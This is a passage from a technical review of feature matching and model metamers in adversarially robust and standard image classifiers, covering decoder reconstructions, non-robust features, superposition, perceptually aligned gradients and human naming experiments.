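The robust features do better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is LPIPS with all three terms, where the standard features are slightly ahead. In the same study, robust features also improved reconstructions by 2.7 dB for VGG16 and by 4.8 dB for a wide ResNet trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

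Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues on their robust AlexNet. The search scored 16.7 dB, with an SSIM of 0.18 and an LPIPS of 0.63. The decoder for the robust network beat it on all three measures. Using a decoder mattered more than using a robust network on SSIM and LPIPS, where even the decoder for the standard network beat the search, with scores of 0.31 and 0.55.

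A decoder learns from its training photographs that fur and a snout usually come with eyes, so it can supply the eyes even if the features don't specify them. Engstrom and colleagues call such additions priors and object to them because the resulting pictures are not fully faithful to the classifier. A prior can also come from a generator's structure alone, without training on photographs. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts Engstrom and colleagues' inversion method but adjusts the weights of a convolutional generator instead of the pixels, which favours natural-looking images.

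In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues show more clearly how much a decoder can supply. They trained a GAN to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel images from only the 1,000 class scores of a ResNet-152. Even the standard network's scores gave natural-looking pictures that preserved most colours, textures and backgrounds, but the robust network's scores gave pictures closer to the originals. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the original photographs and preferred the robust version 76.5% of the time. The robust version also had a lower LPIPS distance from the originals, at 0.31 against 0.38.

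But the reconstructions were poor matches. Teterwak and colleagues fed them back into the classifier, counting only those whose originals it had classified correctly. The robust network gave only 54% of them the same class as the original, and the standard network 49%. So a picture can look like the original to a person even when the network that supplied its scores puts it in another class. Feature matching on a standard network produces the opposite error, a picture that matches the target for the network but not for a person.

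The standard network's outputs carry a good deal of information about the photograph, and a decoder that produces only photograph-like pictures can recover much of it. Gradient descent on the pixels fails to recover it because it isn't restricted to photograph-like images, and in a standard network faint patterns can imitate the features of any target. A close match between two unaltered photographs may therefore be a fair sign of shared content, even in a standard network. Adversarial training makes a larger difference for images that someone has optimised.

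The decoders also indicate that robust and standard networks' representations differ in what they contain. Engstrom and colleagues' search alone doesn't establish this, since it might succeed on robust networks only because their gradients are easier to follow. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' pixels-only decoder don't use the classifier's gradients, and both still did better with robust networks.

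More robust networks don't always give better reconstructions. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNets with L2 budgets of 0, 0.5, 2, 3 and 4. (The main text divides these by 255, but the appendix gives 3 for the main model, which fits the step size of 0.5.) PSNR rose with the budget, from 13.1 to 15.6 dB, but SSIM and LPIPS were best at 2. At 4, LPIPS had lost most of its gain over the standard network. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reconstructions were best at budgets of 1 to 1.5. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell steadily as the budget grew, from 54% to 36% for AlexNet, so the most robust networks may no longer encode some details.

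They also enlarged the images tenfold without retraining anything. An enlarged image fills about a hundred times as many positions in the convolutional layer, so far more numbers describe the same content. Reconstructions decoded from robust features improved from 17.2 to 24.0 dB, while those from standard features worsened from 15.1 to 13.1 dB.

### Newer robust models

Two recent studies repeat the gradient search on models other than the original ResNet-50s. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to CLIP, a model trained to give a photograph and its caption similar representations. They made CLIP's image network robust by training it further against changes of up to 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. One version uses no labels and only requires the representation of an attacked image to stay close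 to the original CLIP's representation of the clean image.

The search starts from a nearly uniform grey image and takes 500 steps with an L2 budget of 100. It maximises the cosine similarity between the image's representation and the target's, which depends on their directions but not their lengths. With the original CLIP, the search produced noise. With the robust version, it recovered the target's subjects, colours and layout, and even small pieces of text, although the representation had only 640 numbers. This network differs from a ResNet-50 in architecture, training data, norm and objective, so the effect isn't limited to the setup of Engstrom and colleagues.

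Croce and colleagues also checked the results with other networks. They reconstructed 100 photographs with each model, then used every model to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. The robust CLIP's reconstructions scored as closer to the originals than the standard CLIP's on both a standard and a robust version of DINO, an image network trained without captions or labels. This guards against the bias of scoring a network's reconstructions only with that same network, though the measurements still come from models rather than people.

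Pictures from different random starts differed mainly by small shifts, and some were mirror images of the target. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder also often flipped pictures left to right. Most people would see a mirrored dog as the same dog, but mirroring makes writing read backwards and moves cars to the other side of the road. So even a convincing match can differ from the target in ways that a viewer might count as content.

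*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Lee and Chung trained 60 robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with various methods and random seeds. Under attack, all 60 networks classified 21,899 of the 50,000 training images correctly, and all 60 misclassified another 5,217. Lee and Chung then inverted the representations of images from both groups, starting from noise and taking 5,000 steps. The inversions showed clear shapes for the first group but only noise or distorted fragments for the second.

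The interpretation of the noise depends on how close the search came to the target's representation. If the search reached it, the noise matches the target in representation without sharing its content, and nobody was looking for such matches. If the search stopped well short, the noise shows only that some targets are hard to reach by gradient descent. Lee and Chung favour the explanation that the network fails to extract meaningful features from these target images. Larger networks had far fewer such targets, about 1,600 for the largest network they tested.

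Misclassification alone can't be the cause. Teterwak and colleagues faithfully reconstructed images that their robust network had misclassified, though what their decoder had learned about photographs may have filled in missing information. Engstrom and colleagues used no decoder, and their robust ImageNet network misclassifies nearly two thirds of images under attack, yet randomly chosen targets gave recognisable results. The images that all 60 networks fail on are a much smaller group, however, and a random sample of targets may contain few like them.

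## Why would training against small changes have this effect?

Adversarial training covers only changes of size ε around each training image. On robust networks, however, matching a target takes a change many times larger than ε, and the altered image usually resembles the target. These two effects need separate explanations, because a representation that changes slowly as the pixels change would explain the size of the change but not the resemblance.

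### A slowly changing representation keeps matches far away

Suppose the representation changes by at most L for each unit of L2 change in the pixels. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant (it is the number K from the discussion of exact matches). Let D be the distance between the representations of the source xₛ and the target xₜ, and let x be an altered image whose representation is within t of the target's. Going from the source's representation to the target's by way of x can't be shorter than going directly, so

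D ≤ ‖R(xₛ) − R(x)‖₂ + ‖R(x) − R(xₜ)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − xₛ‖₂ + t

and therefore

‖x − xₛ‖₂ ≥ (D − t) / L

If D is 10 and t is 1, a network with an L of 0.1 needs a pixel change of at least 90. With an L of 10, a change of 0.9 might be enough. Rescaling the features changes D, t and L by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this minimum change.

L is hard to measure because it is the fastest rate at which the representation changes in any direction at any image. A successful match gives a lower limit on L. For example, if an optimiser closes a gap of 9 with a pixel change of 0.5, L must be at least 18. Since a failed search gives no upper limit, the bounded-matching results of Engstrom and colleagues prove that the standard network's representation can change quickly, but only suggest that the robust network's changes slowly.

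The bound sets a minimum distance between the source and any match, but it doesn't determine what the match looks like. A change of 90 is large enough to turn the source into the target, some other animal or noise. The average pixel value, for example, changes very slowly as an image is altered, yet a photograph of any subject can have the same average as the target.

### What the training loss leaves free

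Adversarial training doesn't limit L, because it penalises only classification errors. A ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 dimensions and can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it also stays the same when all the scores rise equally, which brings the total to at least 1,049 directions. In a network with nine classes, such as those in the main experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the total is at least 2,040.

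In principle, one could add v·g(x) to a robust network's representation, where v is a direction that changes no score and g changes rapidly in response to some faint pattern. Every image's scores and the adversarial loss would stay the same, but L could be made arbitrarily large. A low adversarial loss therefore doesn't guarantee that matches are far away.

Trained networks may avoid this because the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation has no component along the free directions, so the loss doesn't push them that way. Those directions are also combinations of features whose effects on the scores cancel exactly, so a faint pattern that strongly changes a single feature will usually change some scores too, which adversarial training penalises. Gradient descent plausibly behaves this way, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

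Some defended networks have fragile inner layers. In *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) froze each defended network and trained a small linear classifier on the output of each intermediate block. Their attack, LAFEAT, runs PGD on a mix of one of these classifiers' scores and the network's own scores. In several defended networks, attacking an early block alone was enough to make the final label wrong.

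The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under attacks of about 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks on the final scores.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Feature scattering | 69.0% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
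| Plain adversarial training | 52.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |

AutoAttack causes nearly all of the drop without using the inner layers, so the main problem with the first three defences is that PGD overestimated their robustness. On the plain adversarially trained network, LAFEAT gains only 0.1 points over AutoAttack. When Yu and colleagues trained a network adversarially at its intermediate classifiers as well as its output, its accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. So the inner layers of ordinary robust networks don't seem especially vulnerable to attacks on labels. But the added classifiers also predict labels, so LAFEAT could miss a fragile direction that carries no information about the class.

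### An image made of three numbers

A toy example shows how a robust model can require a visible change to match a target's representation, yet still allow the matching image to differ from the target in content. Each image consists of three numbers, (a, b, c). The first, a, is a visible quantity, such as the size of a dark shape, and b is the strength of a faint pixel pattern. The third, c, matters to a viewer but not to the label, such as which way an animal faces. The standard model represents an image as a + 50b, and the robust model represents it as a. The source is (0, 0, 0) and the target is (1, 0, 1), so both models represent the source as 0 and the target as 1.

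The standard model's output rises fastest in the direction (1, 50, 0), by about 50 per unit of change. The smallest change that produces a match is therefore about 0.02, and it takes the source to roughly (0.0004, 0.02, 0), which looks exactly like the source. The robust model's output rises by at most 1 per unit, so the smallest change that produces a match is 1. It takes the source to (1, 0, 0), where the dark shape is the same size as the target's.

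But c is still 0, while the target's c is 1. Neither model's gradient has a component along c, so gradient descent doesn't change it, and any other value of c would give the same match.

The standard model's heavy weight on b is not a mistake. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. In each class, a averages y with a standard deviation of 1, and b averages 0.02y with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variation is Gaussian and independent, the two quantities predict the class equally well. The most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for a and 0.02/0.0004 = 50 for b. An opponent who can change the image by 0.1 makes this a bad choice:

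| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images | Smallest change that closes a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 50b | 92% | 2% | 0.02 |
| a | 84% | 82% | 1 |

The toy models are linear, so their outputs change at the same rate everywhere. Training that removes b's influence on small changes also removes it on large ones. A deep network's rate of change varies from image to image, so the same conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for it.

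### Faint patterns that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call patterns like b non-robust features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, a feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the class after the worst permitted change:

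E[min over permitted δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Standard training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because both improve accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also work out what robust training does to two Gaussian classes like those in the toy example. In a slightly simplified version of the problem and for small enough budgets, the model learns the correct means but acts as if each variance s were

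s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variance of a goes from 1 to 1.19 and that of b from 0.0004 to 0.107. Dividing the means by these variances gives a classifier proportional to a + 0.22b, so the relative weight of b has fallen from 50 to 0.22. In effect, robust training mixes the distance learned from the data with ordinary pixel distance. This explains why faint changes lose their power, but not why the representation should agree with people about content, since pixel distance is a poor measure of content too.

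The evidence from real networks comes from feature matching itself. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image, altered it to match the training image's representation, and gave the result the training image's label. They did this once with a robust network and once with a standard one, then trained new networks on the results in the ordinary way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the original test images:

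| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, 3/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, on images matched in a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, on images matched in a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The images matched in a standard network look mislabelled to a person because they still resemble the unrelated images they started from. But a network trained on them classifies 81.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the altered images must contain patterns that are typical of the target's class but too faint for people to notice. A matched pair in a standard network may therefore share information that predicts the label without sharing any content a person would recognize.

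In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image to make a network classify it as a fixed wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so that all its visible features were paired with the wrong label. Networks trained on these images still classified 43.7% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, where guessing would score about 10%.

Training on the images matched in a robust network produced some robustness, but almost none against perturbations of 8/255. To find out why, Crawford and colleagues ran feature matching on the network trained on those images. The altered images again resembled their sources, as they do with standard networks. Training a network only on what a robust network represents therefore doesn't stop it from learning fragile features. Adversarial training has a stronger effect because it tests the new network's own responses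 at every step.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim they do. Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a quirk of one particular network. To find these bugs, they train four more networks the same way from different random starts and check whether the attack changes the four networks' average output. On a standard network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 had little effect on the other four. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%, so larger attacks almost always changed features that all the networks had learned.

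On CIFAR-10, the estimated smallest change that alters these shared features averaged 0.38 in the L2 norm for standard networks and 1.61 for robust ones, or about 2 and 7 grey levels per pixel value. The robust network's features are therefore about four times harder to change, but 7 grey levels is still a small change. These figures are for changing the predicted class, which usually requires a much smaller change than matching a whole representation.

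### Small pieces of visible patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can add such a part faintly without drawing the rest of the animal. A photograph of the whole animal also contains these parts. This would explain why a network trained on images that keep only robust features learns non-robust features again, which is unclear if faint patterns are separate from visible ones.

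To test whether robust and non-robust features are related, researchers trained classifiers on images with random labels, after attacking each image so that a standard network would give it that label. Only non-robust features predict these labels. They then tested the classifiers on images made by matching representations in a robust network, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers would have scored no better than chance. They scored 21 to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24 to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%.

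Because some visible information might have leaked into the training images, Springer and colleagues trained more classifiers on images whose visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. These classifiers scored 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing, but 22 to 24% on the nine-class task. The results show that some non-robust features are tied to visible patterns, but not how many are.

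In a robust network, a faint drawing of a small part of a pattern has little effect, so the search has to produce the larger pattern. The optimised image then contains things a person can recognise, which helps explain the resemblance.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with 2,048 numbers can represent more than 2,048 patterns if each is a direction in the representation and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works when only a few patterns are present at once. If pattern i has strength aᵢ and unit direction fᵢ, the strength that the network reads off for pattern j is

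aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all other patterns i

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other, overlapping patterns make to a pattern's reading. It is usually small, but an attacker can make it large by slightly activating many overlapping patterns. Suppose 1,000 patterns each overlap with pattern j by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.01 raises the reading for pattern j by 1, as much as if pattern j had appeared at full strength.

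*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but cautioned against assuming that this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested how adversarial training affects small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. It reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the standard one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

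Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, because nobody knows all its features. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ImageNet ResNet-18s with training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a small number of learned directions. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' representations more accurately. Less superposition in robust networks could explain this, but a representation that varied in fewer dimensions would also be easier to rebuild, even if its features overlapped just as much.

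Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show more precisely how interference shapes attacks. In their toy networks, the best attack can be calculated, and the changes found by PGD point in almost the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). All 1,000 attempted attacks failed on a toy network with as many dimensions as classes. They also put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers with ten classes. The overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

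These experiments show that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Overlap between classes probably doesn't cause the matches on Restricted ImageNet, because only nine classes share 2,048 dimensions. The patterns the network uses to recognise those classes could still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on these overlaps to future work.

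### Gradients that draw recognisable things

Changing an image to increase a feature's activation in a robust network usually produces something recognisable, such as insect legs, because the gradients that guide the changes resemble such shapes. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

Adversarial training isn't the only way to get them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

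f̂(x) = E[f(x + u)], where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on noisy images and smoothed with noise of σ = 0.5. Images were then altered to raise the network's score for a chosen class, with an L2 change of up to 40. The altered images took on visible features of that class, as they do with adversarially trained networks. With a standard network, they looked like grainy versions of the originals. More noise in the smoothing tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise produced scattered pieces.

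Smoothing also provides a real Lipschitz bound, at least for class probabilities. At any image, the averaged probability of a class changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of L2 distance. For σ = 0.5 this is 0.8, so raising a probability from 0 to 1 takes an L2 change of at least 1.25. The bound is far too weak to explain what happens at a distance of 40, and it doesn't explain the recognisable shapes.

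*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for the shapes. The paper assumes that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface and give another natural-looking image, but most lead off it. A model is off-manifold robust if changes that lead off the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

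This property turns out to be the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. Let g be the gradient of an output, and split it into a part along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. For very small random noise of variance σ² per pixel value, the output's expected squared change is σ²‖g‖². The noise's off-surface part alone contributes σ²‖g_off‖². The off-surface share of the model's sensitivity is therefore

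‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. In the toy example, natural images hardly vary in b, so b can stand for a direction that leads off the surface. The share is then 99.96% for the standard model and 0 for the robust one.

Adversarial training doesn't single out off-surface changes, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it removes sensitivity to them first because the model still has to classify correctly. The model has to respond to some changes along the surface, since they turn one class into another, but it can ignore off-surface changes without losing accuracy. The researchers illustrate this with a related method that penalises the size of the gradient, but they don't give a rigorous proof for deep networks.

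Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the idea. They trained ResNet-18s with several robust training methods at different strengths, estimated the surface with an autoencoder, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed in response to noise along it and off it. The results fell into three regimes:

- With little or no robust training, the networks responded more strongly to off-surface noise than to noise along the surface.
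- With moderate robust training, the response to off-surface noise fell sharply while the response along the surface stayed about the same. Gradients were most perceptually aligned in this range.
- With very strong robust training, the response along the surface fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less aligned.

They used LPIPS to measure how well each gradient aligned with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more realistic. Their results were best at moderate strength, as in the decoder experiments of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, where moderate training budgets gave the best reconstructions.

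In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust to attack. Aligned gradients can therefore be a cause of robustness as well as a side effect of adversarial training.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier covers only the parts of an image that help to predict the class, which predicts that a robust classifier should disregard the rest. In a test on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter A added to each picture (the equivalent of c in the toy example), a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than for a standard network. If this applied fully to representations, a match could show the right animal against any background. But the robust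 networks of Engstrom and colleagues also recovered the shapes of objects from outside their training classes, so their representations keep more than an ideal classifier would need.

### Which explanation reaches beyond the budget?

Stability within the budget can't by itself explain what happens at ten or forty times that distance.

Non-robust features and superposition could both have long-range effects, because they concern the network's weights, which are the same for every image. If training removes the network's sensitivity to a faint pattern near the training photographs, it may remove it elsewhere too. This must happen in a linear model, but in a deep network different units are active for different images, so a pattern that has no effect near one photograph could still affect the network's output far from it. Neither explanation predicts what images the search will produce along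 the way, though the link Springer and colleagues found between faint and visible patterns partly explains them.

Off-manifold robustness best explains both the distance and the resemblance. If the gradient at a photograph points along the surface of natural images, a small step leads to another fairly natural image. If the gradient there also points along the surface, the next step does the same, so the search can travel far beyond the perturbation budget and still produce images that people recognise. Each step requires only that the gradient at the current image points along the surface, which is true at many places because the network was trained on photographs spread across it.

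This argument is incomplete. The proof covers only very small changes to images that lie exactly on the surface, and small errors could add up over thousands of steps. The measurements are of class outputs, whereas feature matching uses the gradients of all 2,048 features, including combinations that don't affect any class score. The argument also doesn't explain why matching works when it starts from Gaussian noise or nearly uniform grey, as it did for Engstrom and colleagues and for Croce and colleagues.

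## Do people recognise what a robust network treats as the same?

Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye that images matched in a robust network resemble their targets. Feather and colleagues showed matched images to 270 people and asked them to name the object in each. People recognised the object far more often in images matched with robust networks than in those matched with standard networks, but less often than in ordinary photographs.

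### Growing an image from noise

The word "metamer" comes from colour science, where it means lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that differs from a reference image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. The reference image is the target of feature matching, and the source is always faint noise around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of about 13 grey levels.

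If A is the list of activations for the reference image and A′ the list for the metamer, the search reduces

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

over 24,000 steps. A step can change the image by an L2 distance of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps. The main experiments use no penalty for unnatural images, since the aim is to see what the network alone requires. To keep zero gradients from stalling the search, Feather and colleagues set the gradient to 1 wherever the layer being matched turns negative values into zeros.

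Each stage of these networks computes its output from the stage before, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage and get the same label. They can still differ at earlier stages. The set of metamers for an image can therefore grow but not shrink from one stage to the next.

People saw a metamer only if its activations matched the reference image's more closely than the activations within a million random pairs of training images matched each other, on each of three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio). The network also had to put the metamer and the reference image in the same one of 16 categories.

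The signal-to-noise ratio is the relative distance expressed in decibels, −20 log₁₀(‖A − A′‖/‖A‖), so a relative distance of 0.1 gives 20 dB. Being closer than random pairs is a weak test of a match, but most matches passed it by a wide margin, with correlations near 1. The small remaining differences in closeness did not predict which metamers people could name.

### Naming the result

The reference images were 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and knife. A photograph or metamer appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300. The participant then clicked on one of 16 category icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so they could not use the original to identify its metamer. In an earlier laboratory test with other photographs, people named 89% of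 unaltered images correctly.

Feather and colleagues first tested ten networks without adversarial training, five of which were trained on datasets larger than the usual ImageNet collection. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the reference image, and people could name them easily. People's accuracy fell at later layers and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Their wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so they don't seem to have picked up even partial information about the category.

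A further experiment included four self-supervised networks, which were trained without labels to give similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. People still named their late-layer metamers at close to chance, so labels are not the cause. Metamers from networks trained on stylised photographs, which discourage reliance on texture, were no easier to recognise than those from standard networks.

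### What adversarial training changes

People named metamers from five adversarially trained networks, built on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, significantly more often than metamers from standardly trained networks. Feather and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the improvement.

The benefit did not appear in networks trained on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones, so training on altered images does not seem to be enough to produce it. Another possible explanation is that fine speckle hides recognisable objects in the standard network's metamers. Adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, taken from Mahendran and Vedaldi, to the search on a standard AlexNet made its metamers easier to name, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

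| Comparison (the condition with more recognisable metamers comes first) | F(1,19), at least | Partial η², at least |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and standard training | 104.6 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial changes and random changes of equal size | 121.4 | 0.86 |
| Standard network with a smoothness penalty and without one | 131.8 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training and standard training with a smoothness penalty | 80.8 | 0.81 |

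F measures how large the difference between two conditions is relative to how much that difference varies from person to person, and partial η² converts the result to a proportion between 0 and 1. The high values show that accuracy moved in the same direction for nearly all of the 20 participants in each experiment, but they don't show by how many percentage points.

Metamers made with the smoothness penalty tended to match the reference image's activations less closely. At an early layer of AlexNet, only 2 of 400 met the conditions under the strongest setting. Like a trained decoder, such a penalty also adds information about photographs that the network itself lacks.

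Late-layer metamers remained harder to name than photographs for every robust network. The scores probably understate the gap, because people can name even a badly distorted image when they have only 16 options. For example, someone could reasonably choose "airplane" for a greyish shape with something like a wing if the alternatives include a clock and an oven.

Feather and colleagues selected metamers that none of at least eight people named correctly, although everyone who saw the original photograph named it. The metamers were matched at the final layer of a robust AlexNet, trained with an L2 budget of 1. That layer holds the 1,000 class scores, which constrain an image less than the representation does. But people also had trouble recognising metamers matched at other late layers.

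### Why robustness is not enough

For any reference image, Feather and colleagues draw four sets of images:

- **H**, the images that people put in the same category as the reference;
- **h**, the part of H that people can't tell apart from the reference;
- **M**, the images that the network puts in the same category as the reference;
- **m**, the part of M that gives nearly the same activations at the chosen layer.

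An adversarial example looks unchanged to people, but the network gives it a different label. A fully robust network would give the same label to every image that people can't tell apart from the original. A metamer is an image that the network represents in the same way as the original. A network passes the metamer test if people recognise all of its metamers as the same kind of thing as the original.

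Neither condition implies the other. A classifier that separated daytime from night-time photographs by average brightness alone would be robust for all but borderline scenes, but it could treat a blank grey rectangle as identical to a beach at noon if their average brightness were the same. Adversarial training makes M cover more of h, but its objective does not directly bring m back inside H.

Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a network's robustness and how often people could name its final-layer metamers. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack, at an L2 budget of 3 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, divided by accuracy on unaltered images. Most of this correlation arose because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both measures than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness ranking,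 the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

Robustness and recognisability could still be related despite that result. With 25 networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. A correlation would also understate the connection if recognisability peaked at moderate robustness, as the quality of decoded images did for Rojas-Gomez and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that a network's robustness ranking is a poor guide to whether people can name its metamers.

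Two modified AlexNets give more direct evidence. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal maps before shrinking them, which keeps fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust to attacks meant to change their predicted label, and more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. But people correctly named LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's (F(1,19) = 71.7).

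The two networks were also similarly resistant to the bounded feature matching of Sabour and colleagues. So a network's resistance to matching a target through a small change is partly separate from whether an unlimited match looks like the target. The evidence is weaker for the representation itself, because LowpassAlexNet's advantage was mainly at intermediate layers and its final-layer metamers improved little.

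Reznik and colleagues found a similar result for labels. Among their 17 additional robust classifiers, neither accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary photographs, nor network size significantly predicted agreement with people. However, all 17 came from the top of a robustness ranking, and this narrow range makes any relationship between robustness and agreement harder to detect.

### Metamers shown to other networks

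If a metamer is unrecognisable to people because of something all image classifiers ignore, other networks should still classify it correctly. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others. The other networks mostly misclassified late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 and from self-supervised networks. They were significantly better at classifying metamers from adversarially trained networks.

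Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities rather than just replace them with new ones, because other networks classify the metamers of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Across 219 layers of the various networks, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones that people could name. Researchers can therefore use other networks to screen for bad matches before they recruit anyone.

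Individual people might also have idiosyncrasies in what they treat as the same, which would make the failures a general property of recognition systems and not a defect of the networks. Nobody can test this in the same way, because searching for one person's metamers would require access to the activity in that person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such idiosyncrasies explain the networks' failures, since changes in training and architecture removed a good part of the problem.

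The responses Reznik and colleagues collected allow a partial comparison. On their generated pictures, pairs of robust classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people and much less often than people agreed with one another.

If the problem is specific to each network, matching several networks at once should reduce it, because an image must then be a metamer for all of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search takes ten steps to match one network, then ten to match the next, and cycles through the group 4,000 times. The groups contained either convolutional networks, such as ResNets, or transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. Each kind came in a standard and a robust version.

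Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable late-layer metamers whether or not the networks were robust. Accuracy on late-layer metamers averaged 42% across the classifiers used for testing, with wide variation, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments. The success of groups of standard networks supports the idea that peculiarities of individual networks cause much of the failure. But a metamer made from a group also has to match more numbers than one made from a single network. "Late" here means 80% of the way through each network, where many layers still record the position of each feature, so the extra information could account for some of the gain.

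Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they ran no trials with people. In their results, groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that resembled the reference, yet other networks often misclassified these images. So even if networks' accuracy tracked people's in the earlier experiments, it may be a misleading guide to how well people recognise new kinds of metamer.

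Another limitation is that a search from noise finds only some of the images a network treats as the same. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a gradient-free search for invariances much further from the reference image. Metamers were closer to their reference images at every depth, for both standard and robust networks. For standard networks, the more distant late-layer images were also much easier for other networks to classify than the metamers. The rate at which people can name metamers therefore depends on the search method as well as the network.

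### Small changes that people notice

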